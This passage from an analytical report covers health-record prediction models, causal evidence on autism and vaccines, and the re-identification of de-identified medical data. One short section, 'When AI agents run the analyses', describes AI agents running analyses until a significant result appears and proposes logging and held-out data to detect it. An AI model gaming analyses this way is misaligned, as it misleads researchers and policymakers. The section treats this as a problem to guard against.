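| 3 | 40% | 20% | Yes |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | No |
| 5 | 10% | 5% | No |
| Total admissions | 2.0 expected | 1.0 expected | 2 actual |

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who was admitted had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who wasn't. A perfect model scores 1.0 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Model A correctly ranks five of the six pairs of admitted and non-admitted patients, all except patients 2 and 3, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

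Model B's scores are half of model A's, which leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged. A nurse with time to visit two patients would choose the same two with either model. But a hospital that planned its beds with model B would expect one admission and get two. Model B's ratio of observed to expected admissions is 2.0, and a well-calibrated model has a ratio close to 1.

A model can just as easily be well calibrated but unable to rank patients by risk. If it gave all five patients a 40 per cent risk, it would predict the right total but would not help in choosing whom to visit. Planners mostly need calibration and doctors need both, so an announcement that gives only an AUC, which measures ranking, leaves out information that both groups need.

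An AUC for a whole population can also make a model look better than it is. Many of the pairs will consist of, say, an 85-year-old who was admitted and a 20-year-old who wasn't, and age alone would rank most of those correctly. A fair test compares the model with a simple alternative. Ellershaw's plan does this with a standard regression that uses the codes in a person's history but ignores their order. The plan is good, as it also covers calibration and separate results by age, sex and ethnicity, but the results have not yet been released from the secure environment.

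### Evidence from similar models

The closest published comparison is Delphi-2M, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025 and predicts rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Its developers trained it on about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British study of volunteers, then tested it without changes on 1.9 million people in Denmark. This is a much harder test than holding back some patients from the same database, because the Danish health system records illness differently. Overall, they found it about as accurate as existing models for single diseases.

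Delphi-2M learned from UK Biobank participants, a far less representative group than the one Foresight learned from. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, who were healthier on average than the population, so anyone who died younger is missing from the data. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, the paper that introduced Delphi-2M, reports that the model picked up biases from its training data. The model's average accuracy across diseases is also a poor guide to its accuracy for any one of them, and a doctor would need the figures for the disease in question.

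Of the models trained on very large datasets, Comet has the most detailed results. Waxler and colleagues tested it on 78 tasks and found that it generally matched or beat models built for each one. The largest version gave well-calibrated predictions of how many clinic visits, emergency visits and hospital admissions a patient would have in the next year, which are the figures a planner would want from Foresight.

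Comet's results were uneven. Among patients changing treatment for high cholesterol, it predicted chronic heart failure within a year with a high AUC of 0.93, but a model built for that one task did better, as specialised models did for every other diagnosis tested in this group. Waxler and colleagues could not explain why. They tested Comet on patients from the same database that supplied its training data, so its accuracy elsewhere is less certain.

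Another model, *SurvivEHR*, uses records from UK general practice. Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues designed it to predict when events will happen and to handle competing risks. A patient who dies of cancer in March can't go into hospital with heart failure in June, so a model that ignores deaths will overestimate later illness among frail people.

The published totals give a rough idea of how shallow Foresight's data are:

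| Model | People | Events | Events per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight, England | 57 million | 10 billion | About 175 |
| SurvivEHR | 23 million | 7.6 billion | About 330 |
| Comet | 118 million | 115 billion | About 975 |

The developers count events differently, and Comet's data start in 2012 and include laboratory results. Even so, Foresight has much less data on each person than Comet.

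*High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) describes a newer patient simulator trained on more than 200 million clinical records. It reports ratios of observed to expected events close to 1.0 for many outcomes and periods. Together with Comet's results, this is strong evidence that this type of model can be well calibrated. Foresight may be well calibrated too, but its data are sparser and come from a more unusual period.

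### When accurate forecasts mislead planners

A model learns how patients, doctors and clerks behaved during the years in its data. Dataset shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. COVID caused an extreme case. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026) trained several forecasting models on patient numbers from before the pandemic and tested them on numbers from after it. A random forest model had beaten two of the others on the earlier data, but no single model was best on the later data. The researchers concluded that hospitals should retrain such models as soon as they have enough new data, but until then planners have to rely on the old ones.

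Foresight has the reverse problem. Only the first 16 of the 62 months in its data came before England's first lockdown. For much of the rest, hospitals were postponing operations and many patients were avoiding hospitals. The calendar tokens may help the model distinguish those months from normal ones, but a good result on data from 2023, the test year, would not show that the model works in 2026.

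Less dramatic changes, such as a change in how a hospital records patients, can mislead planners too, even when the forecast is right. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 emergency admissions a year, including 1,500 patients who go home the same day. It then starts recording those patients as emergency visits instead. A model retrained on the new records will correctly forecast 8,500 admissions. A planner who didn't know about the coding change could conclude that demand had fallen by 15 per cent, although just as many sick people were arriving.

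Unequal access to care causes a different problem, because the records show the care people received, not the care they needed. Two districts might have the same population and the same amount of illness, but one has 12,000 admissions a year and the other has 9,000 because its hospital is far away and often full. An accurate model will forecast 12,000 and 9,000. If officials allocate beds according to the forecast, the second district will get a quarter fewer than the first, which will keep its admissions low and make the forecast come true.

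Retraining a model after its predictions have guided effective care can also make it underestimate patients' risk without that care. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 40 per cent risk of emergency admission, and nurses visit everyone whose risk is above 35 per cent. The visits prevent 100 of the 400 expected admissions, so the retrained model estimates such patients' risk at 30 per cent. They fall below the threshold, the visits stop, and admissions return to 400. To avoid this, the developers need to record who received a visit and estimate what would have happened without it.

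### Why under-recorded groups get worse forecasts

National coverage brings minority groups into the data, but people can still have poor records, for example because they move often, struggle to get appointments or speak little English.

Suppose a fifth of people in every group have heart disease. Those who have it face a 30 per cent risk of emergency admission, and everyone else a 5 per cent risk. Doctors have recorded every case in a majority group of 90,000 people, but only half the cases in a minority group of 10,000. A model that has learned these risks from the majority will assign a 5 per cent risk to anyone without a recorded diagnosis.

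| Group | Predicted admissions | Actual admissions | Observed/expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,000 | 9,000 | 1.00 |
| Minority | 750 | 1,000 | 1.33 |
| Everyone | 9,750 | 10,000 | 1.03 |

Overall, the model looks almost perfectly calibrated. But 1,000 people in the minority group have unrecorded heart disease, and the model estimates their risk at a sixth of the true level. The NHS would miss them if it offered extra help to people with high scores.

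Checking each group separately would reveal this error, but only if the outcomes are recorded properly. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 people in the minority group who need a hospital bed never get one. The records will then show 750 admissions, as the model predicted. The check will miss the error because poor access to care has kept both the illness and its consequences out of the records.

The Foresight team planned to compare ethnic groups. medConfidential points out that the preprint's list of datasets leaves out one that NHS England created during the pandemic to hold the best available record of each person's ethnicity. HDR UK's register entry doesn't list it either. The researchers could still have made the comparison using the ethnicity codes in hospital and GP records, but these are less reliable. Random errors in those codes would place some people in the wrong group, making the model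 appear fairer than it is.

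## From patterns in records to answers about policy

A government that wants to ban, recommend or pay for something needs to understand cause and effect, which even an accurate forecast doesn't show. In April 2025, Kennedy promised that by September his department would know what had caused the "autism epidemic". Federal officials have since warned pregnant women about a painkiller, funded research into many other exposures and started a programme on vaccine injuries.

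Suppose an analyst finds that children with some exposure are more likely to have an autism diagnosis. That finding supports a policy only if several conditions hold:

- The records measure both the exposure and autism correctly.
- The exposed and unexposed children are alike in everything else that affects autism.
- The exposure came before the autism began.
- A child's chance of being in the data doesn't depend on both the exposure and autism.
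- Other researchers find the same thing in other data.

### Is autism becoming more common?

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that 1 in 150 eight-year-olds had autism in 2000 and 1 in 31 in 2022. According to Dolan (2026) in *Why is autism increasing?*, the dispute is over whether the biological rate is rising or society is naming the condition more often.

Doctors diagnose autism from behaviour, using criteria that have widened over the decades. Denmark adopted new diagnostic criteria in 1994 and began adding outpatient diagnoses to its national register in 1995. Stefan Hansen, Diana Schendel and Erik Parner estimated in 2015 that these two changes explained 60 per cent of the rise in recorded autism among children born from 1980 to 1991. The estimate was imprecise (33 to 87 per cent), and autism may also have become more common, for example because parents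 are older and more very premature babies survive.

A new definition can also lower a figure. The measured prevalence of profound autism fell when a CDC study adopted a more precise definition that includes scores for everyday skills, according to The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026).

These changes complicate the search for causes because anything else that grew over the same years, from screen time to organic food sales, will correlate with autism diagnoses. Comparing children born in the same year avoids this problem but leaves detection bias, which arises when doctors look harder for a condition in one group than in another. Suppose 3 per cent of children are autistic whether or not their mothers took a certain medicine. Mothers who took it see doctors more often, so 80 per cent of their autistic children get a diagnosis, against 70 per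 cent of the others. In the records, 2.4 per cent of exposed children and 2.1 per cent of the rest will have an autism diagnosis, so the medicine will appear to raise the risk by 14 per cent even though it has no effect on autism.

### Paracetamol and the sibling comparison

At a press conference in September 2025, President Trump told pregnant women to stop taking paracetamol (acetaminophen or Tylenol in the US) because of a supposed link to autism. The evidence officials cited included a review by Diddier Prada, Andrea Baccarelli and colleagues, which covered 46 studies. Most of those studies had found an association between the drug and autism, ADHD or another neurodevelopmental condition.

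Confounding is an obvious alternative explanation. Women take paracetamol for fever, infection and migraine, any of which might affect the child or accompany inherited traits that do. According to *How many “autisms” are there?* (Sauerwald, 2026), autism is about 80 per cent heritable, although researchers have found the specific cause for only about one autistic person in five. Health records rarely show the genes involved, so analysts can't adjust for them directly.

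Viktor Ahlqvist, Brian Lee and colleagues dealt with this by comparing siblings. Their NIH-funded study, published in 2024, covered 2.48 million children born in Sweden between 1995 and 2019. Midwives' notes and the prescription register showed paracetamol use in 7.5 per cent of the pregnancies. The researchers first compared all exposed children with all unexposed ones, then compared siblings whose mother had used the drug in one pregnancy but not in another. Such siblings share a home and about half their genes.

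The table gives hazard ratios, which compare how quickly diagnoses accumulate in the two groups. A ratio of 1.00 means no difference. The brackets show the 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values that are reasonably consistent with the data.

| Child's diagnosis | All children | Siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 1.05 (1.02–1.08) | 0.98 (0.93–1.04) |
| ADHD | 1.07 (1.05–1.10) | 0.98 (0.94–1.02) |
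| Intellectual disability | 1.05 (1.00–1.10) | 1.01 (0.92–1.10) |

The small association in the whole population disappeared among siblings, as it should if family factors had produced it.

Critics have a serious objection to how the study measured paracetamol use. The records missed some non-prescription use, as Karolinska Institutet (2024) acknowledged, and in surveys elsewhere about half of pregnant women or more report taking the drug. Missing use especially distorts a sibling comparison, because a woman who takes paracetamol in one pregnancy probably takes it in others. If such mothers had used it in 80 per cent of the pregnancies counted as unexposed, a true increase in autism of 24 per cent would appear as an increase of only 4 per cent, which is the top of the Swedish range. The study is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. In its favour, the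 researchers found no higher risk with heavier use among siblings.

Later studies have had similar results. A team led from the University of Hong Kong compared siblings among 124,333 children and found no increase in autism after paracetamol was prescribed in pregnancy, according to *Tylenol during pregnancy doesn’t increase risk of child’s autism or ADHD*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The Hong Kong study also missed over-the-counter use, the Swedish study's main weakness. In an accompanying commentary, Ahlqvist and Lee cite further evidence from Japan, Norway, Sweden and Taiwan and call an effect unlikely. They were judging a field in which they had published a leading study, but records from so many countries are unlikely to all have the same gaps.

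Even if paracetamol did cause autism, that alone wouldn't determine what to advise pregnant women. By age ten, 1.53 per cent of the exposed Swedish children had an autism diagnosis, against 1.33 per cent of the others. If paracetamol caused all of that difference, 500 women would have to avoid it to prevent one diagnosis. Some of them would leave a fever untreated or take a riskier drug instead. CIDRAP cites two papers showing that fewer pregnant women took paracetamol after the president's remarks, so the warning changed behaviour while the evidence for it was weakening.

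Some associations persist in comparisons within families. In *Association of cumulative early medical events and neurodevelopmental conditions*, Carlsson, Larsson and colleagues studied twins and found that medical problems early in life remained linked to neurodevelopmental conditions after allowing for family factors. They read this as a sign of a causal pathway. The finding is stronger evidence than an ordinary association, but something that affected one twin before birth could have led to both the medical problems and the later diagnosis.

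### Aluminium in vaccines and the order of events

Many childhood vaccines contain small amounts of aluminium salts, which strengthen the immune response. Signs of autism often become noticeable in a child's second year, when children are also being vaccinated, so many parents will see the signs soon after an injection whether or not vaccines have any effect. Health records can obscure the order of events because they date autism from its diagnosis, often years after it began.

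In Denmark, Niklas Andersson, Anders Hviid and colleagues studied 1.2 million children born between 1997 and 2018. They added up the aluminium in all the vaccines each child received before the age of two, then followed the children from that age for 50 conditions. The amounts varied partly because Denmark had changed its vaccines over the years, which is useful because parents didn't choose those changes. For each extra milligram of aluminium, the hazard ratio was 0.98 for autoimmune disorders, 0.99 for allergic disorders and 0.93 (0.90–0.97) for neurodevelopmental disorders, including autism.

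Aluminium is unlikely to protect children from autism. A more plausible reason for the 0.93 is that some parents delay vaccinations when a child is already ill or developing unusually, so the child's problems come before the vaccination rather than after it, as people fear. Such delays would also hide a harmful effect of aluminium, but only a small one.

Kennedy called on the journal, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, to retract the study, and it refused. One complaint was that the study had no proper unvaccinated comparison group. Very few Danish children receive no vaccines, and their families differ from others in many ways, so comparing vaccinated children by dose is arguably fairer. Hviid had also led a 2019 study of 657,461 children that compared those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine with those who had not. The hazard ratio for autism was again 0.93 (0.85–1.02),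 but MMR contains no aluminium, so that study did not test aluminium's effects.

Kennedy also objected that the researchers had left out children who died before the age of two, but follow-up began at two, so those children couldn't have received a later diagnosis. A stronger complaint is that many children were too young to have a diagnosis when the study ended, since autism is often recognised at school age.

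*Aluminum-Adsorbed Vaccines and Chronic Diseases in Children* (Scott, 2025) also notes a public dispute over the secondary analyses. With 50 conditions and further analyses by age and birth year, a few alarming results should appear by chance, and critics who pick those out repeat the error of a mass search. The researchers did not review individual medical records. Hviid accepts that very small effects can't be excluded, especially for rare conditions (ContagionLive, *Danish study finds no increased risk from aluminum-containing childhood vaccines*). The American schedule has also long included more aluminium than the Danish one. The study is still strong evidence that aluminium in vaccines did not drive a several-fold rise in autism, which is the claim that would justify a change in policy.

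### Who is in the data

Selection into a database can create an association between two unrelated things. In a hypothetical population, 3 per cent of children are autistic and 10 per cent have asthma, and the two conditions are independent. A hospital database includes 10 per cent of the children with neither condition, half of those with only one and three quarters of those with both. In the database, 14 per cent of the autistic children have asthma, compared with 36 per cent of the other children. An analyst could conclude that asthma, or an asthma drug, protects against autism.

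N3C's planned requirement that patients have at least two visits to be included could have a similar but probably weaker effect. Adding more hospitals with the same rule wouldn't help.

SPARK, a US autism study that researchers are using alongside official records, has a different selection problem because its participants are volunteers and their relatives. It has over 415,000 participants, including more than 175,000 with autism, according to SPARK (2026). The data are valuable for genetics, and SPARK credits them with helping to find more than 100 autism-related genes. They are much less suitable for estimating how common autism is, or for testing whether it is linked to anything that also affects who volunteers, such as education or free time.

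In a letter to Kennedy published by his office (2025), Senator Ben Ray Luján warned that women and girls, people of colour, adults and people with greater support needs have been under-represented in autism research. Linked claims and hospital records would include more of them than volunteer studies do. However, a girl whose autism nobody recognised will still appear in those records as a child without autism.

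### Searching thousands of exposures

The studies of paracetamol and aluminium each tested one suspected cause, whereas exposomics tests every factor on a long list of environmental, medical and lifestyle factors.

Suppose researchers test 2,000 exposures, of which ten really affect autism. If their study is large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting each real effect, they should find about eight. At the conventional 5 per cent significance threshold, about 100 of the other 1,990 exposures will also pass by chance. Only about 7 per cent of the roughly 108 statistically significant results would then be real effects, so a press release announcing any one of them would probably be wrong.

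The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.0025 per cent, and the researchers can expect 0.05 false findings instead of 100. But the chance of detecting each real effect falls from 80 per cent to about 8 per cent, so they will probably find at most one of the ten. They would need more than three times as many people to restore the 80 per cent chance, which is a good argument for national datasets. A less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

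Researchers can also test all 108 candidates in a second, independent dataset of the same size. About six of the eight real effects will pass again, along with five of the 100 false ones, so the share that is real rises from 7 per cent to more than half.

None of this removes confounding. The Swedish association between paracetamol and ADHD was small, but the study included 2.48 million children, so the estimate was precise enough to pass even the Bonferroni threshold for 2,000 tests. The association disappeared when siblings were compared. Data from a second country where women take paracetamol for the same reasons would probably show the same misleading association.

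Researchers who do such searches often acknowledge this. *Prenatal and birth factors associated with child autism diagnosis*, which examined many early-life factors in one birth cohort, describes itself as a scoping study. It recommends that researchers next draw diagrams of the assumed causes to identify confounders, then adjust for them.

### Guarding against false answers

Preregistration means publishing the question, the definitions and the method before doing the analysis. Readers can then see whether a result comes from the planned analysis or is the best of many attempts. It works less well with existing records than in a clinical trial, because researchers may have looked at the data before registering the plan.

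A negative control is a comparison in which the supposed cause should have no effect but the same confounding should appear. In a 2017 Norwegian study, Eivind Ystrom and colleagues used fathers' paracetamol use as a negative control. Children whose mothers had taken the drug for 29 days or more during pregnancy had about 2.2 times the usual rate of ADHD. When fathers had taken it for as long before the pregnancy, the rate was about 2.1 times the usual one. People who take a lot of painkillers may differ from other people in ways that affect their children. This explanation is much simpler than the alternative, which is that the drug acts through sperm as strongly as it does through the womb.

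In target-trial emulation, a method developed by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, researchers describe the randomised trial they would run if they could, then copy it as closely as the records allow. For paracetamol, the trial might enrol women who develop a fever in the twentieth week of pregnancy and haven't yet taken the drug. Half would take it and half wouldn't, and follow-up would start that day. Specifying the trial this way exposes errors that are easy to miss. A woman who gives birth at 28 weeks has had less time to take paracetamol than one who gives birth at 40 weeks, and very premature babies are more likely to be autistic. Comparing women who ever took the drug with women who never did would make it look safer than it is. Researchers avoid this error by following every woman from the same point in pregnancy and classifying her by whether she takes the drug then. Confounding remains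 possible because the women weren't randomly assigned.

### When AI agents run the analyses

AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, can write and run thousands of analyses in the time a researcher once needed for a few. The same question can be analysed in many ways, and agents make this old problem much larger. For a single exposure, an agent might try five definitions of use, four periods of pregnancy, five computable phenotypes for autism and ten sets of confounders, which makes 1,000 analyses, or two million for 2,000 exposures.

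If an exposure has no effect, 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. Analyses of the same children overlap, so the true figure is lower, but an agent told to find a link can keep testing until it finds one. Correcting for multiple tests works only if somebody knows how many tests were run. The programme therefore needs a log of every test the agent ran, including those it discarded. It also needs to withhold some data from the agent for a single final test.

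Agents could improve the evidence too. Researchers could have an agent run every defensible version of an analysis and publish all the results, so that readers can see whether the answer depends on one odd choice. Agents also make it easier to repeat other people's studies. But their agreement shouldn't count for much if they are all copies of one model, because they could all make the same mistake about which confounders matter.

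### The Autism Data Science Initiative

NIH launched its Autism Data Science Initiative in May 2025 to study what contributes to autism and its rising prevalence. Applicants had one month to apply and submitted 248 proposals, according to an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, *NIH Awarded Other Transaction Agreements for the Autism Data Science Initiative*, 2026). NIH awarded $50.8 million to 13 of them.

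| Theme | Projects |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | 2 |
| Causes | 7 |
| Treatments and services | 2 |
| Replication and validation | 2 |

The short deadline, unusual funding method and opaque review worried autism researchers. They reacted better to the awards, which The Transmitter reported under the headline *Autism researchers ‘pleasantly surprised’ by list of NIH data project grantees*. Outside scientists and then NIH staff had rated the proposals, a committee of NIH executives had recommended a list, and the NIH director had made the final choice from it. The auditors found that the agency had followed the rules, but they did not assess whether these were the best 13 proposals. NIH officials told them that some strong applications went unfunded.

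Most of the projects examine how environmental factors affect people with different genetic backgrounds, according to The Transmitter's *Meet the Autism Data Science Initiative grantees*. These factors include pesticides, air pollution, diet in pregnancy, birth complications and stress. David Amaral of the University of California, Davis, who did not receive a grant, said this area of research had lacked funding and attention. The data sources include SPARK, Medicaid claims and a national survey of children's health. Becaris Publishing's *NIH funds data-driven Autism Data Science Initiative* lists machine learning, causal inference and exposome-wide searches among the methods.

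Research on vaccines seems to have received no special priority. In Disability Scoop's *NIH Moves Forward With Major Autism Research Initiative* (2025), Helen Tager-Flusberg, an autism researcher at Boston University, referred to work on vaccines and autism that failed to win funding.

Two of the 13 awards fund replication, which is unusual and sensible. Judy Zhong, who leads the replication centre at Cornell University, said in GBH's *Amid funding cuts and public health battles, NIH issues autism research grants* (2025) that her team will run another team's model on new data and compare its accuracy with the original claim. This is a good test of a prediction, but to test a causal claim the replication teams would also have to challenge the choice of comparison group, for example by looking at siblings.

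NIH presented progress from all four themes at a public webinar in August 2026. The event page, NIH's *Autism Data Science Initiative (ADSI)* (2026), lists the speakers but no findings. The awards run for two to three years from September 2025, so most results should arrive in 2027 and 2028, long after Kennedy's deadline. Autism genetics has moved faster. Three preprints expanded the list of high-confidence autism genes in October 2026, according to The Transmitter's *De novo variants help untangle autism’s genetic threads* (2026), though nothing links them to the initiative.

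### The vaccine-injury programme of October 2026

On 8 October 2026, HHS (2026) announced what it called agency-wide actions on vaccine injury. Three days earlier, NIH had opened a clinic in Maryland for people who report health problems after vaccination. CMS proposed to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects such reports nationally. Electronic health records will have to capture vaccine-related problems, and the CDC is modernising VAERS so people can file a report from a phone.

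HHS argues that the government has ignored people injured by vaccines and failed to study who is vulnerable. In *RFK Jr. Announces New Clinic for People Injured by Vaccines*, Stieber (2026) reports for the *Epoch Times* that Bhattacharya said the clinic would develop "the science of preventing vaccine injuries". Brianne Dressen, whom NIH treated in 2021 after she had a COVID-19 vaccine, called the clinic a step in the right direction. Part of this case is sound. Vaccines do occasionally injure people, VAERS receives reports of only a fraction of the problems that follow vaccination, and a clinic may help patients whom other doctors have turned away.

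Jake Scott, the doctor who wrote the commentary on the Danish study, accepts that VAERS should be easier to use. In CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, he objects that the payments and the clinic both collect claims that a vaccine caused an injury without verifying any of them. VAERS accepts every report without judging whether the vaccine was responsible. It also lacks a count of people vaccinated, so it usually can't be used to calculate a rate.

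Paying doctors to report illnesses after vaccination could increase the number of reports without any increase in vaccine injuries. Suppose 1,000 children fall ill by coincidence in the month after a vaccination. If doctors report 5 per cent of these cases, VAERS receives 50 reports. If payment raises the share to 40 per cent, it receives 400, eight times as many. Doctors aren't paid to report the same illnesses in unvaccinated children, so the extra reports can't show whether vaccinated children fall ill more often.

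VAERS can still give a useful warning. In July 1999, the CDC published 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants who had received RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine, and recommended postponing further doses. Researchers then confirmed the risk by comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. Scott's point is that the reports prompted the investigation, but researchers needed the comparison to reach a conclusion. HHS could meet much of his objection by committing to such comparisons for every signal. For sudden illnesses, researchers can compare a child's risk in the weeks after vaccination with the same child's risk at other times, which removes all fixed differences between families. That design suits seizures better than autism, which has no clear date of onset.

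The new field in health records could have a more lasting effect than the payments. When doctors record a problem as "vaccine-related", their opinion becomes a code that analysts can link, count and use to train a model. The model would learn which illnesses doctors blame on vaccines, and someone who didn't know where the code came from might take its output as independent evidence that vaccines cause those illnesses.

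Critics also argue that HHS has started from its conclusion. Kennedy campaigned against vaccines for years before taking office. In January 2026, he reshaped the federal autism advisory committee with people who shared his views, including on a link between vaccines and autism, according to Advisory Board (2026). He has also sought state-held medical records to look for such links. Gorski (2026), a surgeon and longtime opponent of the anti-vaccine movement, calls the clinic a likely sham in *RFK Jr. is definitely coming for your vaccines (part 12)* and complains that HHS announced no budget, structure or leadership for it. However, a missing budget doesn't prove bad faith.

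A preference for one conclusion can bias results through choices that the records don't settle, such as which illnesses to count, how soon after a vaccination they must appear and which of several analyses to publish. The autism initiative has outside reviewers and replication teams to check some of those choices. HHS has not yet described similar checks for the vaccine programme. It could start by publishing its definitions and planned comparisons before the paid reports arrive.

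## De-identified data and the risk of re-identification

N3C and NHS England's secure environment both let researchers work on de-identified records. These records don't show names or addresses, but someone who already knows a few facts about a patient may still be able to find that patient's record and read the rest. American and European law treat this risk differently, and "de-identified" doesn't mean the same in both places.

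### From a name to a total

Take Joan Price, the imaginary heart patient whose history showed how Foresight works. Her data could take any of these forms:

| Kind of data | What it contains | Who could tell it is about Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Name, address, heart failure on 9 March 2022 | Anyone who reads it |
| Pseudonymised | "Patient 48213", birth date, heart failure on 9 March 2022 | Whoever can match the code to her name, and perhaps people who know her |
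| De-identified under US law | Birth year, broad area, heart failure in 2022 | Possibly someone who knows a lot about her medical history |
| Anonymous | A count of 4,200 women with heart failure in her region | Nobody, by any realistic means |

"De-identified" is the loosest of these terms. In England it usually describes pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name. In the United States, HIPAA also gives it a legal definition.

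### The American and European tests

HIPAA gives hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify records. The first, called Safe Harbor, requires them to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, photographs, every date more exact than a year, and most places smaller than a state. They may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. They must group all patients aged 90 or over, and they must not actually know that the remaining details could identify someone.

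The other way is expert determination, in which a person with suitable statistical knowledge decides that the risk of a recipient identifying anyone is "very small" and documents the reasons. HHS sets no numerical limit for "very small". Some experts approve a dataset only for a fixed period, because new sources of information could make it easier to identify people later. Data that carry the tokens used for linkage need expert determination, since Safe Harbor doesn't allow codes derived from a patient's details.

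HIPAA's privacy rule no longer restricts the use of data that meet either de-identification standard, although HHS accepts that some risk of identification remains. The rule still covers N3C's limited data set, which meets neither standard and can include dates and ZIP codes.

The UK and the European Union apply a broader test, which is whether anyone could identify a person by "means reasonably likely to be used". The phrase comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the UK kept in its own law after Brexit. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the test in guidance that it adopted in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office adopted guidance on anonymisation techniques for data protection*. An organisation has to consider the cost and time needed to identify someone and the technology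 available, but not purely hypothetical risks.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) guidance *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who searches the internet, reads old newspapers and asks around. If this person could probably single someone out, the data are still personal data and data protection law still applies. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because Parliament changed the law in June 2025.

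Whether de-identified records count as personal data can depend on who holds them. A hospital that keeps the list matching codes to names still holds personal data, but the same records may be anonymous to an independent recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The EU's highest court took a similar view in September 2025. A contractor working on the hospital's behalf can't rely on this argument.

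The same dataset can therefore pass the American test and fail the European one. For example, a hospital might remove all 18 identifiers from its maternity records but keep each mother's birth year, the first three digits of her ZIP code and the year of each birth. If one mother gave birth at 52 and a local newspaper ran a story about her, the data would still satisfy Safe Harbor as long as the hospital didn't know about the story. But a motivated intruder could find the story, pick out the only matching record and read the rest of her history, so the data would be personal under the UK test.

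medConfidential argues that Foresight's de-identified training data remain personal data, and reports that the researchers and the ICO agree. Removing names from the records therefore did not exempt the project from data protection law.

### How few facts it takes

Consider a district of 20,000 people and a dataset that gives each person's date of birth and sex. Over 80 birth years, there are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations. If people are spread evenly, the chance that none of the other 19,999 shares a given person's combination is:

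(1 − 1/58,400)^19,999 ≈ 0.71

About 71 per cent of residents are therefore the only person with their combination of birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. The real figure will be somewhat lower because populations are less evenly distributed, but HHS cites estimates that this combination is unique for more than half of Americans.

Replacing the birth date with a birth year leaves only 160 combinations in the district, each shared by about 125 people. HHS estimates that about 0.04 per cent of Americans are unique by birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code. Safe Harbor therefore protects well against someone who knows only such basic facts.

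To identify a person whose record is unique in a dataset, someone also needs a source that contains names and shares some details with that record. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter roll for Cambridge, Massachusetts, and used birth date, sex and postal code to find the state governor's record in a medical dataset without names.

Medical histories are much harder to protect than birth dates, because each dated event multiplies the number of possible combinations. Three hospital visits on different days within five years could fall on about one billion combinations of dates. Even if all 57 million people in England had three such visits, spread evenly over the period, about 95 per cent of them would have a unique set of dates. Someone trying to identify a patient would not need to know the patient's age, sex or address. Relatives, colleagues and employers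 often know when a person was in hospital, and many people post such dates online.

Other detailed data have the same weakness. *Anonymization* (Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues, 2024), a review in *Science Advances*, describes a study of 1.5 million people's movements in which four known places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. The wearable data that NIH hopes to add to its platform would raise similar problems. *Smartwatches for Autism Research* (Avula, 2025) cites research in which simple machine learning re-identified people from de-identified activity data.

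A traditional remedy is k-anonymity, which Sweeney proposed after finding the governor's record. The data holder blurs or deletes details until every record matches at least *k* − 1 others on the facts an attacker might know. With *k* = 5, a woman of 74 might become one of five women "aged 70 to 79". This can work for a table with a few columns. But Gadotti and colleagues report that even *k* = 2 badly damages the data once an attacker might know 10 to 15 attributes, and a medical history can contain hundreds. They add that most researchers no longer consider de-identification a promising way to anonymise data.

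### Australia's published records

On 1 August 2016, Australia's Department of Health published the medical billing records of a tenth of the population on a public website. The data covered Medicare services from 1984 to 2014 and subsidised prescriptions from 2003. According to the national privacy regulator's report (OAIC, 2018), the dataset contained about three billion lines and had about 1,500 downloads in just over a month.

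To protect privacy, the department had encrypted the identity numbers of patients and doctors, given only birth years, merged the states and territories into four regions and removed very rare services. It had also moved each patient's dates by up to two weeks, but it moved all of a patient's dates by the same amount, so the number of days between two events stayed exact.

In September, three computer scientists at the University of Melbourne worked out how to decrypt the doctors' numbers. The department had published a description of its encryption method, and people on Twitter had been discussing the weakness for weeks. The department took the data down the day it learned of the problem.

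The same team then tried to identify patients without breaking any encryption. Vanessa Teague, a member of the team, searched for her own record first. The data included 17,310 women with her birth year. Of these, 59 had given birth in the same two years as she had, and 23 of those lived in her state. None had given birth on her children's exact birthdays, so she wasn't in the sample. If she had been, anyone who knew those birthdays could easily have found her.

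Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Health Data in an Open World*, found that more than 55,000 other mothers were exposed in this way. They counted a mother as unique if no other woman born in the same year had given birth within four weeks of each of her delivery dates. Moving dates by up to 90 days would still have left more than 9,000 mothers unique, and would have ruined the data for many studies of pregnancy.

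The team also tried to find well-known people in the data, using details from Wikipedia and news stories about births, operations and sports injuries. Their 43 searches produced seven unique matches, including one for the captain of a professional football team. They thought three or four were probably right. One man in the data seemed to be a senator who had once had tuberculosis, but the match was false. National statistics showed four tuberculosis tests for men of his age group in that state and period.

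Culnane and colleagues added up what Medicare paid for each patient in 2014 and found that nearly 900,000 of 2.1 million patients had a unique total. A private health insurer knows many of its customers' claims, so it could have used such totals to match customers to their records and read decades of their medical history without anyone finding out.

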